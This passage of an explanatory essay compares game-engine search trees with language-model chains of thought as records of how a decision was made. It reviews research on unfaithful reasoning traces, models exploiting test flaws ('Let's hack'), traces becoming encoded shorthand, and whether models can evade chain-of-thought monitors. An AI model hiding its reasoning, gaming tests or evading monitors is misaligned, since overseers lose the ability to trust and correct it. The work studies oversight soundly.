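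In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold some information about the rook's later move to h4. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much this reduced the network's probability of choosing the right move.

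The square where White's second move would land was unusually important. Copying its activations in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The squares central to the first move and to the alteration also mattered, as expected. The most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

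The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. They set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop in the right move's probability from 50% to 18%. A simple probe, a small model trained to read information out of the activations, identified White's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random parameters.

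Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead where they were most likely to find it, in about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They tested only a single line of play, so they don't claim that the network compares alternatives as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found signs that the network processes several lines of play and positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

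For an auditor, this means that a prior can reflect look-ahead as well as a first impression. If Leela searched the knight puzzle, the tree would show a high prior for the knight move from the first simulation. That prior may already reflect the rook's checkmate, before the search has added the rook move to the tree. If so, the tree would be missing a line of play that affected the decision, with no sign that it was missing. The researchers tested only the priors, but the value output draws on the same layers, so it may benefit from the same look-ahead.

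### MuZero's unreadable nodes

In an AlphaZero tree, an auditor can at least tell which position each number belongs to. The program applies the rules of the game to produce every new position, so each node is a board position that anyone can set up. This is not true of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which plans without being given the rules. According to *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021), MuZero has to learn a model of its environment, a reward function, a value function and a policy.

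MuZero's first learned function turns the current board or screen into a vector, a long list of numbers. A second takes a vector and a move and returns another vector, which stands for the situation after that move. A third computes a prior and a value from each vector. These vectors are the nodes of the search tree. DeepMind trained the functions only to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, and did not require that anyone could reconstruct the board from the vectors.

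The visit counts at the top of the tree still determine MuZero's move, just as in AlphaZero, but the node after move B is a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. In chess, an auditor could follow the labels on the branches and set up the board that B and then X would produce, but nothing guarantees that the numbers at that node represent that board. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the top of the tree, so lines further down can include illegal moves. In a video game, the auditor would need a simulator as well as the labels to find out what the real situation would have been.

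This makes mistakes harder to diagnose. If the value after B is too high, MuZero's model may have produced a vector that misrepresents the position, or the value function may have assigned too high a value to an accurate vector. In AlphaZero, only an error in the value function is possible, because the rules determine the position.

Hubert and colleagues developed Sampled MuZero for tasks with too many possible actions to list, such as moving a robot's joints. It draws a random sample of actions and searches only those. An action missing from its tree may therefore have been excellent but not sampled, whereas a legal move with zero visits in AlphaZero was available to the search but scored too low for the program to try.

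### A correct tree of wrong evaluations

Even a complete tree of ordinary board positions can accurately record a serious misjudgement. Go programs have a weakness with cyclic groups, in which a chain of stones forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. Strong programs, including KataGo, have treated such a ring as safe when the opponent was close to capturing it, and players who knew of the weakness have used it to beat them. The tree behind such a losing move would pass every check that the calculation was recorded correctly.

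Averaging doesn't remove this error, because the same ring appears in nearly every position below the current one, and the network overrates its safety in all of them. More simulations help only if some go deep enough for the network to recognise the capture.

Experiments by Sandmann and colleagues show that searches deal much better with mistaken priors. They worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer, and found 8,648 chess puzzle positions where the right move was the first choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network ended up preferring a quiet move.

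The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had identified was still active in these positions, but the network's last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

In 97.0% of the 8,648 positions, the network's value output scored the position after the right move higher than the position after the wrong move the network preferred. When the researchers ran the kind of search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the right move.

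The formula λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)) explains the difference between these puzzles and the cyclic groups. As visits accumulate, λ shrinks and the prior loses its influence on the result, but the values keep theirs. A long enough search will therefore usually correct a bad prior, provided the prior isn't close to zero, but it won't correct a bad value that the network repeats throughout the tree.

### What it is worth to locate an error

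Those who defend the tree as a record can accept nearly all of this. They reply that because the tree causally determines the decision, an auditor can trace an error to a particular position and number, even when nobody can explain the number.

In one puzzle from Sandmann and colleagues, the network gave the right move a probability of 5.8%. Suppose a short search visits this move a few times but fails to play it. The stored tree would then show a prior of 0.058 beside a high value. An auditor who knows the solution could tell, without examining the network, that the prior was at fault and the value was not. Researchers who want to know why the prior was so low would then know which position and output to investigate. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 63.4% of their positions, the right move was still in first place until the last processing step in the network's layers.

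An auditor can also work out how large an error would have to be to change the move. In the ten-simulation example, if B's evaluations had been 0.4 instead of 0.5, the program would still have played B, by six visits to four. At 0.3, A and B would have tied with five visits each, and at 0.15 the program would have played A by six visits to four. An auditor who suspects that the network slightly overrates B can therefore conclude that a small error didn't decide the move.

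A tree also gives an auditor more to check than the transformer's list of 30 percentages. The list has only one figure for each move, such as a 75% chance of winning for B, and checking that figure means judging the whole rest of the game. In the tree, B's figure comes from estimates for later positions. A stronger engine or an exact solver can often settle the estimates for positions closer to the end of the game, as in Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles.

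This kind of audit depends on an independent source of correct answers, because the tree does not mark which of its values are wrong. If one badly misjudged position has raised the average for a move, its value will probably stand out from those of neighbouring positions. With a cyclic group, thousands of positions share the same error and their values are consistent, so an auditor with no outside knowledge would have no reason to suspect any of them. Finding one bad value also doesn't show which other positions the network misjudges, because that depends on what the network has learned.

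Locating errors is therefore most useful to developers who can check positions independently and retrain the network on the ones it gets wrong. It is much less useful in areas without solvers or stronger engines. If a bank used a tree search to plan its lending, a rejected applicant could learn that the branch for approving the loan had a value of −0.2, and that 0.1 would have changed the decision. The applicant would still not know what in their application had led the network to that value.

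## The view that a chain of thought is only testimony

If the bank used a language model instead of a tree search, the rejected applicant might get several paragraphs about their income and debts. But the applicant couldn't tell from those paragraphs whether income and debts had led to the rejection. Sceptics therefore treat a chain of thought like a witness's statement.

### Why nothing guarantees the trace

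Sceptics first point out that a chain of thought has no rule, like AlphaZero's, that turns the record into the decision. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues write in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026) that no theory connects the meaning of a trace to the answer, beyond the basic fact that extra tokens change the probabilities of later tokens.

An auditor with a copy of the model could feed it the prompt and the finished trace and check that it gives the same answer again. This would show that the prompt and the trace together lead to the answer, but not whether the trace contributed anything, because the model could still get the answer directly from the prompt.

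The same network writes the trace and the answer, so a trace can also fit an answer closely without having caused it. For example, a learned tendency to reject applicants from a certain postcode could make the model more likely both to emphasize an applicant's debts in the trace and to answer "reject".

Training could in principle tie the answer to the trace, but the usual rewards for correct answers don't do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in 2025, on problems with known solutions. The model wrote a trace and an answer, a program checked the answer, and training made the whole output more or less likely depending on the result. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that this method divides the reward equally among the tokens. When the answer is right, a false or irrelevant step gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Steps that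 lead to wrong answers should become rarer over many problems, but the reward doesn't discourage false steps that don't affect the answer.

AlphaZero isn't rewarded for explaining its moves either, but its rule for choosing a move uses the search's visit counts regardless of what it learned in training. With a language model, only experiments can show whether the answer depends on the chain of thought.

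### The hint test

The best-known experiments look for something that influenced an answer but is missing from the trace. They follow four steps:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a cue towards a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the model now answers C, they count the cue as having influenced it.
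4. They read the trace from the second run to see whether it mentions the cue.

The result is the share of influenced answers whose traces mention the cue. If a cue changes 40 answers out of 200, and 10 of those 40 traces mention it, the rate is 25%. The other 160 questions don't count because the cue didn't visibly influence them.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. In their traces, the models justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Both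 models are now very old, and neither had the training that later reasoning models receive.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barez and colleagues report that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Anthropic also found that when training by reward made models use hints more often, their traces still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, according to *Lie to Me*. The structural argument predicts this result, because rewarding a model for the right answer does not reward it for writing down where the answer came from.

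### A larger test in 2026

*Lie to Me*, a preprint by Richard Young, repeats the hint test on 12 reasoning models, several from late 2025 and early 2026. Young asked each model 498 questions from two standard sets of exam and science questions, and for each question picked a random wrong option as the target of every hint. In 10,276 cases, a hint written into the prompt moved the answer to the target. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the traces, and it classed 69.7% as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

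Young also scored the same traces by a second method, which first searched for key phrases and passed only the traces without them to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagree:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
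| A tag in the prompt lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give different results for the professor hint because they count different things. The phrase search counted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the single judge counted only traces it thought relied on the hint to reach their answer. Nearly all the traces therefore seem to have mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. An auditor reading the other half would still know that the opinion was in the prompt, and could test whether it affected the answer.

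This makes any single rate hard to interpret. R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, while a study by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues cite, found 59%. Young suggests his figure is higher than Anthropic's because his hints were more explicit, R1 had since been updated and he defined acknowledgement more loosely. Comparisons within his data are safer. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained almost none of the variation. Newer models acknowledged hints more often than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% to 89.9% and the Qwen family's from 56.3% to 68.3%.

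The results also depend on which text an auditor can read. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The test did not include the leading closed models.

### Contradictions without hints

A model might handle an artificial hint differently from the influences in an ordinary question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They put pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", to 15 leading models of the time. A consistent reasoner must answer yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

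Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, gave inconsistent answers to two questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it reasoned that places on different continents are too far apart for "south of" to mean much, and answered no again. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the reversed one in 126 of 200. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but the model applied a different standard when the names were swapped.

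To avoid counting random slips, the researchers asked each question in 4,834 pairs ten times and counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The share of correct answers had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, the model had to lean generally towards yes or no on questions of that type, and its errors had to go in that direction. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs. Earlier versions of the study gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

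Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfectly faithful here, although it failed to mention about three-quarters of the influential hints in Anthropic's test. The two figures have different denominators. Anthropic's rate covers only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all their pairs, including those where the model had the relevant facts and no bias affected its answers. Their method would also miss a bias too weak to reverse many answers.

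The contradictions might arise only because rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. In a typical model, however, about 18% of the contradictory pairs used different arguments with the same facts. The researchers also found signs in the models' activations that the lean toward one answer was partly present before the reasoning began.

The same study looked at university mathematics competition problems. One asked for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The trace contains no such examination, so the step is invalid, although the final answer, n = 1, is correct. The step is also evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model must have reached the right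 answer some other way, perhaps by guessing or from memory. In a separate chat, the same model classed the step as an invalid deduction.

Arcuschin and colleagues think a trace is still useful, but more for discounting an answer when the reasoning is visibly bad than for certifying one. Contradictions in a witness's story are a reason to doubt it, but the story can be false even without them.

### What sceptics recommend

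Barez and colleagues consider a trace faithful only if its steps are correct, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. This is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness, because a trace that accurately reported an arithmetic mistake the model relied on would fail. The trace must give enough insight into how the model reached its answer, but they don't require it to record every internal computation.

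Barez and colleagues think the way transformers compute makes even this difficult. To work out 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division at the same time. A trace has to present one sequence of steps, so it will usually describe only one of these routes. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mostly from small models.

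One example used to support this view fits the argument less well. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what such numbers add up to. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools. The model gave this explanation after answering, not while working towards the answer, so the example shows only that models can describe their own workings inaccurately.

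Barez and colleagues think people should keep using traces to communicate, but should not treat them as explanations without further checks. They surveyed 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and 244 of them presented the chains as a way to interpret the model. Among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, 17 did so. They propose checks such as altering individual steps and intervening on the activations behind them, to find out which steps the answer depends on.

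Kambhampati and colleagues go further and object to the words "reasoning" and "thinking". They prefer "intermediate tokens", because they think using the usual words assumes what researchers would have to prove. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly understood something. When a person says "aha", they are reporting a change that has already happened in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the only change for the model's next step was the addition of one more token.

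Kambhampati and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on incorrect traces did not hurt performance. In one, from their own group, Llama and Qwen models trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers answered questions better than models trained on correct traces. The group reports similar results from mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, much as strings of gibberish can sometimes get a model to ignore its safety training. On this account, a trace could be very useful to the model even if it doesn't mean what a reader takes it to mean.

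Kambhampati and colleagues warn that traces can create false trust. In another of the group's studies, people who couldn't check the answers were more likely to accept wrong ones if they saw the trace, or a summary of it, than if they saw only the answer. They conclude that trust should come from checking the solution. This is good advice for a maze or a proof, but a bank has no correct answer to check a loan decision against. Even where someone can check the answer, the check wouldn't show why the model gave it, which is what an auditor wants to know.

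Their claim is also narrower than their title suggests. They accept that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people can interpret, and argue only that the tokens don't need one. This repeats the structural argument, and it doesn't show how often a trace describes what the model went on to use.

### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

A trace that omits a hint may still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. They ran the test on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and at least 80% of the answers influenced by the hint came with traces that didn't mention it. They then tested whether those traces had affected the answers.

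Their method, causal mediation analysis, separates the influence that goes through the trace from the influence that bypasses it. The researchers take the original prompt x and its trace c, and the hinted prompt x′ and its trace c′. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added to the prompt but the trace is still the one written without it. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt has no hint but the trace is replaced with one written under the hint's influence. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original prompt and trace. If adding the hint alone raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If replacing the trace alone raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

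When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger when a tag in the prompt gave the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking certain options. So traces that never mentioned the hint often helped to change the answer, partly by making the other options less likely.

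This is good evidence that a trace can affect the answer even when it leaves out something that influenced the model. But such a trace can still mislead an auditor. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write down only the facts that favour C, and those facts then lead it to answer C, the trace has affected the answer but doesn't show why the model selected those facts. In the same way, an applicant's postcode could lead a bank's model to write a paragraph about the applicant's debts that never mentions the postcode.

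Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether sampling more traces, rather than longer ones, would make a mention of the hint more likely. They drew many samples for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% with 16 traces, while for the two Llama models it stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for the other two kinds of hint. The researchers take the rise as a sign that many of the traces that omitted the hint were merely incomplete.

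The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. If 16 out of 128 samples mention a hint, a single trace has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, but the chance that at least one of 16 traces does is about 90%. So the figure for 16 traces can be high even when seven out of eight traces don't mention the hint. Someone auditing a past decision has only the trace that came with it. Still, an auditor who can rerun the model could use repeated samples to find influences that the original trace left out, at least for hints that the model mentions some of the time.

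### What any explanation leaves out

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a broader objection in the 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. Researchers can't compare a trace with the model's real reasoning, because nobody knows what that was. According to the essay, they instead test whether the question affects the answer only through the trace. Human explanations would fail that test too. People leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, some because they are unaware of them and others because a full list would be too long.

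The essay adds that a trace can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it. If a question is easy, a model may work out the answer at once and then write the reasoning and the answer as two reports of the same thing. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which cut traces short to see whether the answer was already settled, also warns that reasoning written after the conclusion may still be faithful. Conversely, an answer might depend entirely on the trace, but through a code hidden in the wording rather than the argument a person would read there.

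Nostalgebraist is especially doubtful about experiments that alter a trace. If an experimenter took control of your voice, made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let you finish a sentence about the language of Paris, you might say "French". The experimenter would then call you unfaithful for contradicting what you were made to say. A capable model that ignores a planted error may be doing the same sensible thing. Nostalgebraist later added a note that the essay's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment was wrong or confused, though not in a way that changed the main conclusion.

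The comparison with people is fair, but it supports the view that a trace is testimony. When a bank manager explains why she rejected a loan, an investigator looking into discrimination checks her explanation against her decisions on similar applicants from different postcodes. If traces are about as reliable as human explanations, they need the same kind of check, which AlphaZero's visit counts don't need.

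The hint test is best understood as a test of whether a trace is complete. A trace that omits an influential hint leaves out something that affected the answer, and the results from 2023 to 2026 show that this happens often enough to matter. The test can't show that the rest of the trace had no effect on the answer, because the researchers change only the prompt and not the trace. A mention of the hint also doesn't prove that the model relied on it, since a model might mention the professor's opinion in passing and choose C for some other reason.

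An auditor can use the same method on a real decision. To find out whether a postcode influenced a loan decision, they can change the postcode, keep the rest of the application the same and run the model several times on each version. If the rejections become approvals, the postcode mattered, whether or not any trace mentions it. But the auditor has to suspect the postcode first, and a trace that covers only income and debts gives them no reason to.

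## The view that a chain of thought is a working part of the decision when the task needs it

A model can take account of the hints and the postcode without writing anything down, because registering a fact such as a professor's preference for C takes very little computation. Some researchers therefore think that hint tests are a poor guide to harder problems, where the model can't get from the question to the answer in one pass through its layers. On those problems, the trace has to carry intermediate results from one part of the calculation to the next. The text then helps to produce the answer, which gives it at least some of the standing of AlphaZero's visit counts as a record of the decision.

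### Why long calculations go through the text

In one puzzle, you start from a whole number and count the steps it takes to reach 1. At each step, you halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. From 8 it takes three steps. From 7 it takes 16, by way of 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and so on. From 27 it takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. Nobody knows a formula that gives the count directly, so the usual way to find it is to go through the steps.

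Suppose a transformer had 60 layers and each layer could carry out one step of the puzzle. A single pass could then get from 7 to 1 but not from 27 to 1. Real layers don't match steps so neatly, but their fixed number sets the same kind of limit.

A model makes a new pass for every token it writes, but extra passes alone don't remove the limit. During a pass, each layer can use activations from earlier positions, but only those from lower layers. A result that layer 40 produced at an earlier position is available only from layer 41 upwards. In a 60-layer model, a calculation that relied on activations alone would therefore move up one layer with every step and run out of layers after 60 steps, however many tokens the model had written. The model has to write a result down to start again from the bottom layer, so Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps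 must go through the chain of thought at some point.

If the model writes 27, 82, 41, 124 and so on, each pass does only a little work. But it wouldn't have to write every number. In this simplified picture, it could take 60 steps in one pass, write down the number it had reached, and take the other 51 in the next. The argument shows that some intermediate results must appear in the text, but there might be very few.

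Nwadike and colleagues define search as a process in which a system passes through a series of states, with both its next step and its decision to stop depending on its current state. The puzzle fits this definition. They cite Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical result that an idealised transformer allowed to write t tokens before answering can carry out any calculation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Nwadike and colleagues add that a trace with a fixed number of steps would not be enough, because some searches would always need more.

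These results concern what a model can calculate, but a model can also get an answer without calculating it. The number 27 is a well-known starting point for this puzzle, so a model may have memorized that the count is 111. An auditor has to rule out memory and lucky guesses before arguing that a trace must have contributed to an answer.

### The trace as stored state

In computing, the state of a process is the information it carries from one step to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a reasoning trace is best understood as a state that the model stores outside itself. They describe a run of the model as one function, M, applied again and again:

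Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the prompt, M(Sₖ) is the token the model produces from all the text so far, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end. When the model picks tokens at random, the random seed counts as part of the input.

The formula leaves out the activations that a transformer keeps from earlier positions. Levy and colleagues explain that keeping them only saves time, because the model could recompute the same activations from the tokens. The activations may contain conclusions that nobody can read in the words, but the prompt and the text so far determine them. An auditor with the model, the prompt, the trace and the seed can therefore reproduce each next token, or change a token and see how the rest of the run differs. A trace resembles a search tree most closely in this respect, although the rule that produces the answer is the entire network.

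A chain of thought can serve as the model's state without being a log of how it reached the decision. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. An observer could easily misread the board, even though the person couldn't solve the problem without it.

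The paper's main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each one depends on all those before it:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The program writes one number at a time and needs the first five to compute the sixth. But someone who saw only the list would not see the multiplications and couldn't be sure how the program got 42. Levy and colleagues then imagine a version that computes two numbers at a time and writes only the second, leaving 1, 5 and 42. Another version adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back, so its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. These numbers determine the result just as strictly as the originals, but a reader who took them at face value would misunderstand every one. An auditor looking at the vectors in MuZero's tree is in much the same position.

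The necessity argument therefore supports the claim that a trace helps determine the answer. It doesn't show that the trace is complete, or that its words have the same meaning for the model as for a reader.

Levy and colleagues go further and treat it as established that traces are not faithful explanations. Their examples show only that a trace could work as a private code. They ran no experiments, and much of the research they cite shows models leaving things out of their traces or ignoring details in them, which is different from writing in code. Levy and colleagues also allow that the words may keep roughly their ordinary meaning, since an elaborate code would go against the model's early training on human text or take extra computation.

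Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that AI judges who read a trace could only partly tell which steps had changed the model's chances of reaching its answer, even though the trace was in ordinary language.

### Clues that a model has to work out

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied the necessity argument to the hint test. Its researchers repeated an Anthropic experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, an open Chinese model, and then made the hints, which they call clues, harder to understand.

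METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions, because a model can get those right by luck. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any clue. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If there had been a clue in the second run, a researcher might have attributed those 16 answers to the clue and called the traces unfaithful for not mentioning it. METR instead used difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, and kept only the ones that a model had failed in all ten attempts. A model that then gave the right answer with a clue had almost certainly used it.

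The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One looked like a programmer's note and gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4056. In another, colleagues exchanged emails about a brainteaser, and one mentioned that adding 4 to the solution gives the target number.

The researchers tested which clues a model needed its trace for by asking it to give the clue's answer immediately, without reasoning. They called a clue trivial if the model's estimated chance of getting it right was at least 99%, and counted it as requiring a trace if the chance was 1% or less. The clues METR had copied from Anthropic's test, including the professor's opinion and the tag listing the answer, were trivial for all three models. The models could use these clues without writing anything, so the necessity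 argument is no reason to expect them in the traces.

METR measured faithfulness in two ways. The strict measure required the trace to acknowledge the clue, which models didn't do reliably even when the clue was complex. The relaxed measure also accepted a trace that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. In METR's illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace presents multiplying 8 by 2 as something the model dreamt of, and later adds 7 to get 23. It fails the strict measure because the dream is made up, but passes the relaxed one because it includes the whole calculation.

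Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three that, on the relaxed measure, plausibly neither showed the model's steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model might have solved the maths problem without using the clue.

The dream example shows how much the relaxed measure misses. The trace records how the model got to 23, but gives a false account of why it was doing that sum. Sceptics similarly complain that search trees record the calculation but not the reasons for it. An auditor could at least find out where the sum came from by comparing the trace with the prompt.

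METR also tested whether OpenAI's model o3 could tell that a model had used a clue when o3 was given the maths problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and correctly classified 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It detected about 99% even when the clue was trivial. Evidently, a trace can look unlike an attempt to solve a maths problem even when it doesn't mention the clue.

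These figures would be less impressive if clue use were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 involved a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct. That may be acceptable if people only use the flags to choose which traces to read more carefully.

METR's detector also had an easier task than an auditor would. The runs with clues used problems that were too hard for the model, while the runs without clues used problems it could sometimes solve, and the prompts differed too. The researchers had to firmly instruct the models to use the clues, because otherwise Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. They describe clue use as a strained stand-in for the behaviour people worry about. The study is good evidence that a model's reasoning tends to appear in the trace when the model needs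 the trace to do it, but weaker evidence about how well anyone could detect misconduct in ordinary use.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites their paper as finding that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation and models have to reveal their reasoning. According to METR, the DeepMind team worked in parallel with different models, which it prompted to reason before answering, while METR studied the separate traces that reasoning models produce. The agreement between the two makes it less likely that METR's result came only from the clues or models it chose.

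### Decisions that don't need a trace

This does little to help the rejected loan applicant. A model could probably weigh an income, a few debts and a postcode in a single pass, so it could use the postcode without writing about it. METR gives a very similar example, in which a model that takes protected characteristics into account when it reviews a résumé may show no sign of this in the trace.

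Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might be informative. The model may be unable to do the task without writing (necessity), or it may be able to but tend to write its reasoning down anyway (propensity). Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces, which lets an overseer catch many cases. But Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this depends on necessity. A habit of writing reasoning down could disappear with the next round of training, while a limit on what the model can do in one pass is harder to get around.

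Even on a hard task, the necessity argument applies only to the reasoning that is too long for one pass. Suppose a model plans a large software project and also decides to favour one supplier. It would have to write out the planning, but it might be able to favour the supplier without writing anything about it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace could contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and they leave open whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning.

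METR suggests that overseers could sometimes make a simple behaviour harder. For example, a model might be able to lie in a single pass, but if an investigator questions two copies separately, both have to tell the same lie, and coordinating it may take reasoning that they need to write down. An auditor could try something similar with a loan decision by asking for detailed comparisons between many applicants. This would make the task longer, but a simple preference for some postcodes could still influence every comparison without appearing in any of them.

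### What could end the usefulness of traces

Korbak and colleagues, more than 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, describe readable traces as a useful but fragile opportunity. They think developers should monitor traces alongside other safety measures and regularly test whether the traces are still informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training could remove this advantage.

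With enough training that rewards correct final answers, shorthand that helps the model could replace wording that people understand, because those rewards don't require the trace to be in good English. The text would still determine the answer just as much, but it would be more like the Catalan record with 10 added to every number.

Another danger is rewarding a trace for how it looks. If a developer penalises traces that are too long or contain offensive material, the model could learn to leave out the penalised words without changing the reasoning behind them. Korbak and colleagues explain that this pressure can also be indirect. The same parameters usually produce the trace and the final response, so training the response to please people can affect the trace too. If raters can see the traces, their ratings may also reward traces that make a good impression. The researchers don't reject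 all training on traces, because some of it might make models reason more safely.

AlphaZero's training does not depend on whether people like the visit counts in its search tree. If a developer added a reward for trees that looked sensible to chess teachers, the network might give different priors and the program might play worse. But the move would still follow from the visit counts, and each visit would still mean that one simulation had passed through that move, because the program's code fixes what a count means. In a chain of thought, by contrast, training can change what a word does for the model while the word looks the same to the reader.

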